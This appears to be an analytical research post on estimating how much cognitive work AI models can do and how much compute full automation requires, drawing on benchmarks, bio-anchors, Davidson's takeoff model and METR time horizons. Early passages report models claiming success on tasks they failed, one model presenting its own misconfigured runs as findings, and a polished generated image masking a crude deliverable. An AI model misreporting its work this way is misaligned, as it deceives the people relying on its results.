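Models' own reports are a poor guide to whether they have succeeded. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of tasks that span several office applications, in which an Opus model reported that it had finished the job in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. These are older models, but The Decoder's account of AA-Briefcase suggests that better models' failures are harder to notice, because they meet the obvious requirements but miss details scattered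 across several documents. A separate AI reviewer can do some of the checking, but someone still has to find the errors it misses. Anthropic uses one on every change to its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Missing context also lowers some scores. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks based on private code licensed from real businesses, in areas such as billing and tax where each firm has its own rules. The best model, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. New employees would also struggle with unfamiliar code in their first week. A firm could spend part of the year of engineering on giving a model the records and conventions it needs, so such results may understate what models can readily do. Knowledge that colleagues have never written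 down would be harder to supply.

Finally, many tasks are valuable only as parts of a larger job. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The coding was competent and the writing was clear, but the mistake left the work with little value. Adding up separate tasks therefore overstates what a model can deliver. Counting only completed projects understates it, because a failed project may contain a lot of usable work. For example, a model that gets 69% of steps right would complete only 16% of five-step projects if the steps succeed independently.

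### Which way the errors run

Benchmarks that use short, well-specified tasks probably overstate the share of work that models can do, and lenient grading makes this worse. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI agent that it had tuned on earlier models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude and misshapen 3D model. A grader has to open the project in the right software to notice the flaws, and current agents are weak at that.

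Human graders can disagree about the standard too. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) summed up the results as "minimally sufficient" most of the time. That may satisfy an employer who needs an internal memo, but it won't satisfy a client paying for expert advice. Mertens and colleagues also found that AI has improved broadly and gradually, with few sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If so, many tasks are close to the passing standard, and a small change in that standard can greatly change the share of tasks that models are counted as able to do.

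Slow adoption has the opposite effect, making usage data understate what models can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But trying a chatbot takes minutes, while rebuilding a claims department around one may take a year and needs managers who want to do it. Quick tests can also understate what models can do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks when he tried to automate his own job, and noted that he could have done much more to help the models. The second agent that criticised drafts for the Remote Labor Index improved results without any change to the underlying model, a kind of gain that the definition of "readily" allows for.

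Some users think the models are already much better than the strict tests imply. Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Both qualifications considerably lower the share of work it can do.

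Low use can also reflect price rather than slow adoption. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. A task doesn't count towards the automation share if the only model that can do it costs more than the wages it saves. On balance, scores above 50% on self-contained tasks overestimate the share of all work that current models can automate, and the zero from Epoch AI's tests underestimates it.

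### Two ranges for late 2026

One way to combine this evidence is to divide cognitive work into three kinds, weight each by its share of pay before AI, and make low and high estimates of how much of each models can readily do.

| Kind of cognitive work | Share of pay | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained work at a computer | 30% | 25% | 60% |
| Computer work that depends on context or colleagues | 40% | 5% | 25% |
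| Work in person | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| All cognitive work | 100% | 9.5% | 29.5% |

For self-contained work, the low estimate is somewhat above Fable 5's result on the Remote Labor Index, because newer models are better and the definition allows a year of engineering. The high estimate is below the 71% on GDPval to allow for checking and for work that barely passes. For work that depends on context, results range from 3% on AA-Briefcase to 39% on private code, and software is probably the most favourable case. The shares of pay are guesses, but they matter less than the success rates, since moving ten points of pay from the second row to the first changes the totals only to 11.5% and 33%.

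A reasonable range for all cognitive work is therefore 10% to 30%, with a best guess a little under 20%. This is well above an estimate of 1–10% for the models of late 2024. The range includes 20%, the point at which takeoff is defined to begin, so takeoff may already have started.

For AI research, a natural starting point is Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of work that Claude leads. If 27% of that work is extra work that would not have been done without AI, as in the company's 2025 study of its engineers, then measuring against the pre-AI workload removes 7 of the 26 points. The other 19 are about 20% of the 93 points that remain. The true share could be as low as 15%, because people still supervise these tasks and the ratings are the company's own. But the 26% reflects current practice, and a year of engineering with the same models might move many tasks from "collaborates" to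 "leads". If that roughly doubled the share, 45% would be possible. The range for AI research is therefore 15% to 45%. It is higher than for cognitive work in general because so much of the work is code that computers can test, and because AI companies build tools for their own researchers first.

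## From a share of tasks to a full-automation requirement

The best models of late 2026 were trained with roughly 10^29 effective FLOP and can readily do 10% to 30% of cognitive work. This is a single point on the automation curve, and how much it should change a forecaster's estimate of the compute needed for full automation depends partly on their initial estimate.

### Estimates from before the evidence

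In 2020 no model did enough paid work to be much of a guide, so forecasters used comparisons with brains instead. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. A TAI is one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra didn't trust any single comparison, and so spread the probability over six, leaving some for the chance that all six were too low.

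| Hypothesis | What sets the training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
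| Long horizon | The brain-sized network, with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

The lower extreme is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10^27, partly because models already needed far more data than people do (GPT-3 had learned from about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading). The upper extreme is the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10^4 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

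For the three horizon hypotheses, the calculation is roughly

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *n*

*F* is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, *H* is the number of seconds of experience in each training example, and *n* is the number of examples. Cotra set *F* at about 10^16, ten times the brain's rate, and expected such a network to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. If it needed 10^15 one-second examples, training would take 10^31 FLOP, which is about Cotra's median for short horizons. A year lasts 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the same number of year-long examples would require 3 × 10^38 FLOP, close to the long-horizon median of 10^38. Cotra named *H* as the biggest source of uncertainty. *H* is a property of the training problem and differs from a finished model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete.

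All of this is speculative, and the range from 10^27 to 10^41 is so wide that the forecast depends as much on how the estimates are weighted as on the biology. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that the odd-looking extremes cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would give nearly the same forecast.

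Davidson started with Cotra's distribution and added one order of magnitude, because full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI. Davidson also cut the chance of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. The resulting median was about 10^36 FLOP for full automation, and a gap of four orders of magnitude put the requirement for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks at about 10^32 FLOP. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved 3x a year, two years of progress would lower both by a factor of nine, to about 10^35 and 10^31 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

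Davidson knew that other people's estimates were lower and reran the simulation with a median requirement of 10^31. Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude moved the median date for full automation about ten years earlier, from 2043 to late 2033. In Davidson's comparison of the model's inputs, the requirement also had the largest effect on the speed of takeoff.

In an early estimate that didn't rely on brains, Epoch AI asked in 2023 how well a language model would have to imitate scientific writing before an expert judge needed a whole paper's worth of text, or much more, to tell it from a person's. The researchers then estimated the compute this would take using a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction errors to its size and training data. They treated the result as a soft upper limit, because developers may find methods that need less compute than imitation.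 They therefore reduced each value's distance from 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of the original, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30.

### What unfinished automation rules out

If a model trained with *C* effective FLOP cannot do all cognitive tasks, the requirement *R* must be larger than *C*. The forecaster deletes the part of their distribution at or below *C* and scales up what is left:

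P(*R* = *x* | *R* > *C*) = P(*R* = *x*) / P(*R* > *C*), for *x* > *C*

Suppose someone's beliefs about log₁₀ *R* follow a bell curve centred on 35, Davidson's median with 2022 algorithms, with a standard deviation of four OOMs. About 7% of the curve lies below today's 10^29. Removing that part, because full automation hasn't happened yet, moves the median only from 10^35 to 10^35.3. If the curve is centred on 30 instead, 40% of it lies below 10^29, and removing that part moves the median from 10^30 to 10^32.1. The update is therefore largest for people who expected full automation to need the least compute.

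In both cases the estimate of the compute needed for full automation goes up. Forecasts that start from current models usually end with a lower requirement than before, so something else must be lowering it.

Ruling out every requirement below 10^29 is also too strict. The requirement assumes two to five years of experiments, but developers have had models at 10^29 for a few months at most. They have had models at 10^27 for about two years. So it seems fair to rule out requirements up to about 10^27 almost completely and to treat those between 10^27 and 10^29 as unlikely.

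Cotra made a graded cut of this kind in 2020, on economic grounds. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and if a transformative AI had been available for that price or a few times more, some company would surely have paid for it. Cotra therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, made no cut above 10^27 FLOP, and reduced the size of the cut evenly in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and less than 5% of any other hypothesis's.

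In its 2023 forecast, Epoch AI also took account of how long developers had spent at each level of compute. Let *R* be the level at which the expected wait for transformative AI is one year. The chance of still not having it after *t* years at level *C* is then

exp(−*t* × (*C* / *R*)^0.3)

The exponent 0.3 only controls how gradual the cut is. Epoch AI entered eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. Under the same formula, a full year at 10^29 FLOP without full automation would leave a requirement of 10^28 with 14% of its original weight, 10^29 with 37%, 10^31 with 78% and 10^33 with 94%, before the forecaster rescales the weights to total 100%. The evidence against requirements a little above today's level is therefore mild.

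This arithmetic doesn't use the tasks that models can do. A model's success at a task shows only that the threshold for that task is no higher than *C*. Full automation requires as much compute as the task with the highest threshold, so success on some tasks can't set an upper bound on the requirement. To lower the estimate, a forecaster has to assume some link between the tasks models can do and the ones they can't.

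### From 10^36 to 2 × 10^32

Davidson's model links partial to full automation through the gap, the number of OOMs of compute AI needs to go from doing a small share of tasks to doing all of them. If the gap is known, adding it to the compute needed for the small share gives the full-automation requirement. The best-known attempt at this calculation is the 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten credits to John Crox and which has three inputs.

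The first is the effective compute of the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crox estimated this at about 10^27 FLOP. Neither company had published its model's size, so Crox inferred the sizes from the prices customers paid to use the models.

Crox judged that companies could use these models to automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. The evidence was indirect. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR, the models had scored about as well as human experts who worked for roughly four hours. Crox also guessed that a researcher who earns $500,000 a year might pay $500 a month for AI help with core tasks, which is 1.2% of the salary. Such evidence makes 2.5% plausible, but it fits 1% or 5% almost as well.

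The last input is the gap, which Crox took from Davidson: two OOMs from 1% to 20%, and four more from 20% to 100%.

A model at 2.5% has already covered part of the way from 1% to 20%. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that every doubling of the share takes the same number of OOMs. Going from 1% to 20% takes 4.3 doublings over two OOMs, or 0.46 OOMs per doubling. Going from 1% to 2.5% takes 1.3 doublings, or 0.6 OOMs. That leaves 5.4 of the six OOMs, and 10^27 × 10^5.4 is about 2.5 × 10^32. Crox arrived at about 2 × 10^32.

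The same rule works for other inputs. If *s* is the share in per cent, between 1 and 20, and *G* is the whole distance from 1% to 100%, a third of which lies below 20%, then

log₁₀ *R* = log₁₀ *C* + *G* × (1 − log *s* / (3 × log 20))

Crox also tried gaps of 4.5 and 8 OOMs. With *C* at 10^27, the formula gives these requirements.

| Share of AI research automated in late 2024 | Gap of 4.5 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
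|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10^31 | 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 2.5% | 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^32 |

With a gap of six OOMs, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by 1.5 OOMs. With the share fixed at 2.5%, narrowing the gap from 8 OOMs to 4.5 lowers it by 3.1 OOMs. A tenfold disagreement about the share of tasks models can do therefore changes the requirement about half as much as the disagreement about the gap, which nobody has observed. Crox wrote that the result was fairly robust to the level of current automation, which is true only because the result depends mostly on the gap.

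The drop from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 is also a little smaller than it looks. Davidson's study gives 10^36 for 2020 algorithms, but the interactive version of the model, which Crox edited, uses the same number for 2022 algorithms. If the 2022 equivalent of the study's figure is 10^35, the drop is 2.7 OOMs rather than 3.7.

Crox's recalculation moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028, but the lower requirement explains only part of that shift. The recalculation also raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x a year to 12x. The faster growth alone would have moved the date to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone would have moved it to 2032. The lower requirement therefore accounts for six of the roughly 11 years if that change is applied last and eight if it is applied first. The order matters because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower.

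Astral Codex Ten attributes the earlier date to growth alone, and in particular to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had put that progress at about 30% a year, but later data suggested 200%. This explains well why the old forecasts were too slow, but it leaves out the lower requirement, which accounts for more than half of the change in Crox's result. The distinction matters because the evidence for the growth correction is much better. Epoch AI estimated the growth rates from data on many models, while the lower requirement depends on a guess of 2.5% and a borrowed gap.

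### One observation and two unknowns

The trouble is easiest to see with today's numbers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the automation share rises evenly from 20% to 100% over a gap of *W* OOMs, and that models at 10^29 do 30% of the work. They have covered 10 of the 80 percentage points, an eighth of the gap, so seven-eighths remain:

log₁₀ *R* = 29 + 0.875 × *W*

A gap of two OOMs gives a requirement of 10^30.75, four gives 10^32.5, and eight gives 10^36. All three are consistent with what models can do today, because there is only one equation for two unknowns, the requirement *R* and the gap *W*.

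More careful measurement of the share would help only a little. For a share *a* of at least 20%, the general formula is

log₁₀ *R* = log₁₀ *C* + *W* × (1 − *a*) / 0.8

With a gap of four OOMs, ten percentage points of share are worth only half an OOM. Finding that the true share was 20% instead of 30% would raise the requirement from 10^32.5 to 10^33. Results from older, weaker models can supply further equations, but these describe the part of the curve that AI has already passed.

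The assumption of an even rise is also questionable. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates the compute for shares between 20% and 100% by interpolating between the two ends, and the curve in the interactive model climbs quickly at low shares and slowly at high ones. This unevenness has a fairly small effect on the estimate. For example, if the step from 20% to 30% used up a twentieth of a four-OOM gap instead of an eighth, the requirement would be 10^32.8 rather than 10^32.5. A few very hard tasks at the end of the curve could raise the requirement much more, but they would do so by making *W* larger, so they are not a separate problem.

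If the gap is wide enough, evidence of partial automation can raise the estimated requirement. A forecaster who began with a requirement of 10^35 and a gap of eight OOMs would have expected models to reach 20% at 10^27 and 40% at 10^29. If models reach only 30% at 10^29 and the forecaster keeps the same gap, the requirement rises to 10^36. A forecaster who began with 10^35 and a gap of four OOMs would have expected models to reach 20% only at 10^31, so the same 30% lowers the requirement to 10^32.5.

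Most people are unsure about the gap and wouldn't hold it fixed. Suppose a forecaster starts from 10^35 and four OOMs, and then learns that models do exactly 20% at 10^29, two OOMs sooner than expected. They can lower the requirement, widen the gap or do some of each. If their beliefs about the two are independent bell curves with standard deviations σ_R and σ_W, Bayes' rule divides the surprise as follows:

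fall in log₁₀ *R* = 2 × σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_W²)

The less certain estimate changes more. With standard deviations of four OOMs for the requirement and two for the gap, the requirement falls by 1.6 OOMs to 10^33.4 and the gap widens to 4.4 OOMs. A forecaster who was much surer of the requirement, with a standard deviation of one OOM, would lower it by only 0.4 OOMs and widen the gap to 5.6.

Beliefs about the requirement and the gap probably aren't independent. Davidson's simulations give them a medium positive correlation, on the grounds that if full automation needs some kind of training that takes a very large amount of compute, AI could probably do 20% of tasks with far less. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same standard deviations of four for the requirement and two for the gap, the surprise lowers only the estimated requirement, to 10^33, and the gap stays at four orders of magnitude.

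A forecaster who believes the requirement and the gap are tightly enough related can estimate both from the compute at which models reach 20% automation. In one comparison, Davidson pairs a requirement of about 10^33 with a gap of three OOMs, 10^36 with four, and 10^39 with six. After conversion to 2022 algorithms, these pairs put the 20% mark at 10^29, 10^31 and 10^32. If models did reach 20% at 10^29, the lowest pair fits, and it implies a requirement of 10^32 with 2022 algorithms. But Davidson chose the pairs by judgement, so this estimate is no more reliable than that judgement.

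Davidson had already met this conflict. In 2023, AI did very little paid work, but simulations that combined a low requirement with a wide gap implied that it should be doing much more. Davidson discarded any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development on AI software and hardware. The simulation then drew new values for every input except the requirement, because Cotra's distribution for the requirement already allowed for the absence of transformative AI, and a second correction would have counted that fact twice. Because the whole adjustment fell on the other inputs, the median gap in the simulations is 3.3 OOMs rather than four.

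Partial automation therefore lowers the estimated requirement only for a forecaster who already has a view of the gap, and the size of the reduction depends largely on that view. If the gap is about four orders of magnitude, automating 20% to 30% of tasks at 10^29 implies a requirement of 10^32.5 to 10^33, at least two orders of magnitude below Davidson's starting point. Without any view of the gap, the same share implies little more than that the requirement is above 10^29.

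### A share of AI research and the whole economy

Crox's 2.5% was a share of AI research, but the 2 × 10^32 figure was meant to cover every cognitive task in the economy. A critic can fairly object to this step because AI research suits current models unusually well. A model could do a third of it and still be of little use to a nurse or a union negotiator. Davidson's own model includes a difference of this kind. In it, AI may have automated 40% of research and development tasks by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in the general economy.

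One reply is that the correction is small. Suppose the models of late 2024 could do 1% of all cognitive work rather than 2.5%. With a gap of six OOMs, the requirement rises from 2.5 × 10^32 to 10^33. For late 2026, the estimates are 15% to 45% for AI research and a little under 20% for all cognitive work. If we use 30% for AI research and 20% for all cognitive work, a gap of four OOMs gives requirements of 10^32.5 and 10^33, respectively. In both years, using the broader share raises the requirement by roughly half an OOM.

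This reply deals with the share but assumes, without strong reason, that the two curves have equally wide gaps. The hardest task in the economy can't be easier than the hardest task in AI research, since AI research is part of the economy, and it may be much harder. If AI needed six OOMs instead of four to get from 20% to 100% of all cognitive work, a share of 20% at 10^29 would imply a requirement of 10^35, and the evidence from current models would not change Davidson's starting figure.

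Defenders of the shortcut can also argue that the share of AI research tasks is what matters for dates, because an AI that could do all of them would improve algorithms far faster than people do. In Crox's version of the model, full automation of research and development raises effective compute by six or seven OOMs within a year, enough to automate everything else even if that required several OOMs more. This may be right, though Davidson warns that progress could stall if researchers, human or artificial, ran short of chips for experiments. But even if a high requirement would not delay full automation for long, that is no reason to think the requirement is low. A forecaster estimating the requirement for all cognitive work should start from the broader share and allow for a wider gap than for AI research alone.

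## Estimating the requirement from task time horizons

To estimate the compute requirement from the share of tasks automated, a forecaster must already have a view of the automation gap. Time horizons measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, and that length has grown regularly enough for forecasters to extrapolate it. To use them, a forecaster must instead assume how long a horizon would amount to automating a given kind of work, then count the doublings left and estimate how much effective compute they will take. The best data are on software, so this method gives a requirement for automating coding first.

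### How METR measures a horizon

METR has people and AIs attempt the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, such as writing a function or training a classifier, comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Typically about four software engineers attempt a task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times. If only two succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the length is four hours, while an ordinary average would be five. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

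Each AI then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR records whether it succeeds. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Written in terms of the horizon, as in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

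Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *s* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *s* is 0.7. The chance rises to 80% for tasks a quarter as long, so the 80% horizon is about four hours. The 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

A horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI works on them. A model with a four-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take an engineer four hours, and it usually finishes much sooner than the engineer would.

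The tasks are tidier than real work, since they have a clearly defined scope and need little outside context. METR checks each one for sixteen features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above eight.

### The trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model could do it, and the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Over the following nine months, horizons grew about sixfold, or doubled every three and a half months.

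By then METR was running short of hard tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This cut the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the length of the rest.

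The November 2026 update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or roughly a factor of ten a year. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

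The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about those lengths, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even that is tolerable here, since a factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, or about four months of progress. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

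### Counting doublings to an Automated Coder

The forecasting group AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model around this trend. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster chooses the horizon such an AI would need, and the model converts it into an amount of effective compute. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, allowing for shortages of chips and money and for AI's own contribution to research. Later stages cover the automation of research judgment and progress beyond human level. (A newer version can also start from how much AI speeds up engineers.)

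The required horizon is the hardest input to choose. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one, at 80% success, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Neither number is based on a measurement. One year may seem too short because large software projects occupy many engineers for several years, and it isn't obvious how to count the time of people who work in parallel. Kokotajlo replies that the AI's horizon only has to grow fast enough for it to be able to do each longer task by the time that task comes up, though a colleague at the AI Futures Project admits to not fully understanding this argument.

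With *H* for the required horizon, *h* for today's, *d* for the months each doubling takes and *g* for the yearly growth of effective compute in OOMs, the requirement is

log₁₀ *R* = log₁₀ *C* + *g* × (*d* / 12) × log₂(*H* / *h*)

Early in 2026, the best model METR had tested had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about eight hours ten months later, in December. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, or about 2,000 in a year, so going from the projected eight hours to a year takes eight doublings. If effective compute grows 12x a year, or 1.08 OOMs, each doubling has taken 0.32 OOMs. Eight doublings would add 2.6 OOMs to a starting point of 10^29, which puts the requirement at about 4 × 10^31 effective FLOP.

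Eight doublings at 3.6 months each take about 29 months, which gives May 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to replace even AI researchers sooner, in 2027, but mainly because of other evidence.

The date doesn't depend on how fast effective compute is assumed to grow, as long as the growth rate is constant. If effective compute grows 50x a year instead of 12x, each doubling of the time horizon takes 0.51 OOMs, today's models are at 2.5 × 10^30, and the requirement is about 3 × 10^34. But the gap also closes faster, so the date is still May 2029. An estimate of the requirement therefore means very little without the growth rate it assumes.

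The choice of period matters just as much. Over the years when horizons doubled every seven months, growth of 12x a year would have meant 0.63 OOMs per doubling. At that rate, eight doublings require five OOMs, and the total requirement is 10^34 instead of 4 × 10^31. A forecaster needs some reason to expect one rate or the other.

### Does horizon growth follow compute growth?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the price of a doubling is constant and that compute drives nearly everything. They start from two assumptions. The horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. Algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute, *E*:

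*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent β allows good ideas to become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the compute budget, it follows that

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

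where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025 horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. That makes *F* a power law, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of OOMs. It also means that if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves, because the slowdown holds back algorithms as well as training.

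To check this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Adjusting for how efficiently each developer divided compute between parameters and data raised this to 95%. The test is modest, since they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The trend also levelled off somewhat at the top.

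*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such a power law. Suppose a task consists of *n* independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. It completes the task with probability *q* when

*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/*q*) / ε

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that horizon to 138 steps. Error rates usually fall as a power of compute, so each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

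Whitfill and colleagues used their result to forecast what happens if OpenAI's compute grows more slowly after about 2028, as the company's projections implied. In that case, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years because more of the required progress comes after the slowdown begins.

The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AIs doing research improve algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. It also fits later data poorly. Horizon doubling times have fallen from seven months to 3.6, which under the model implies that compute for research and training has been growing about twice as fast in OOMs as before. But Epoch AI's trend for training compute has been steady at about fivefold a year since 2020. Something other than compute seems to have sped up horizon growth, perhaps reinforcement learning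 on programming tasks or AI's own help with research. If the cause was reinforcement learning on a small budget that has since become large, the earlier compute requirement of 0.63 OOMs may return.

### Easier, equal or harder doublings

The AI Futures Model doesn't require equal doublings. It has a parameter that makes each one cost a fixed multiple of the one before. If the first costs *k* OOMs and the multiple is δ, then *D* doublings cost

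*k* × (1 − δ^*D*) / (1 − δ)

or simply *k* × *D* when δ is 1. The results below start from 10^29 effective FLOP and an 80% horizon of eight hours, with 0.32 OOMs for the next doubling.

| Horizon required at 80% success | Each doubling 10% cheaper than the last | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% dearer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^30 |
| One year | 7 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^32 |
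| Three years | 10^31 | 10^32 | 6 × 10^33 |
| Thirty years | 3 × 10^31 | 1.5 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^36 |

The compute required for a one-month horizon hardly depends on the shape of the trend. For a one-year horizon, the shape changes the requirement by a factor of about 70, and for a thirty-year horizon by more than five orders of magnitude. With compute growing 12x a year, models reach the one-year horizon after 1.7 years if each doubling of the horizon takes less additional compute than the last, 2.4 years if each takes the same, and 3.4 years if each takes more.

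People who expect each doubling to take less compute than the last point out that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of compute can produce such an AI, the trend must eventually bend upwards. The trend in the middle column of the table never does. In the column where each doubling takes less compute, infinitely many doublings add up to only 3.2 OOMs, so the horizon becomes unlimited at about 2 × 10^32. A main author of METR's original study calls the argument good, but it shows only that the trend bends eventually, which could happen well beyond a one-year horizon.

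Each doubling of the time horizon could also require more compute than the last. Tasks that take months usually involve other people, while METR's original tasks were all self-contained. Models may also have to practise on month-long projects to get good at them, and each attempt would take far more compute than an attempt at an hour-long one. This is why the length of training examples had so much influence in Cotra's forecast.

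The data so far can't settle this, and the forecast dates depend heavily on it. According to the same METR author, changing this one parameter moves the arrival of an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2050. One reader who set the model to equal doublings got 2042. That is 13 years later than the simple calculation above, which also uses equal doublings, partly because the model's early settings were more cautious. They included a current doubling time of 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo still required a time horizon of three years. Going from 70 minutes to three years takes about 12 doublings, which at 5.5 months each would end in late 2031. The remaining decade presumably comes mostly from the model's projected slowdown in compute growth.

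### Uneven steps on the scale

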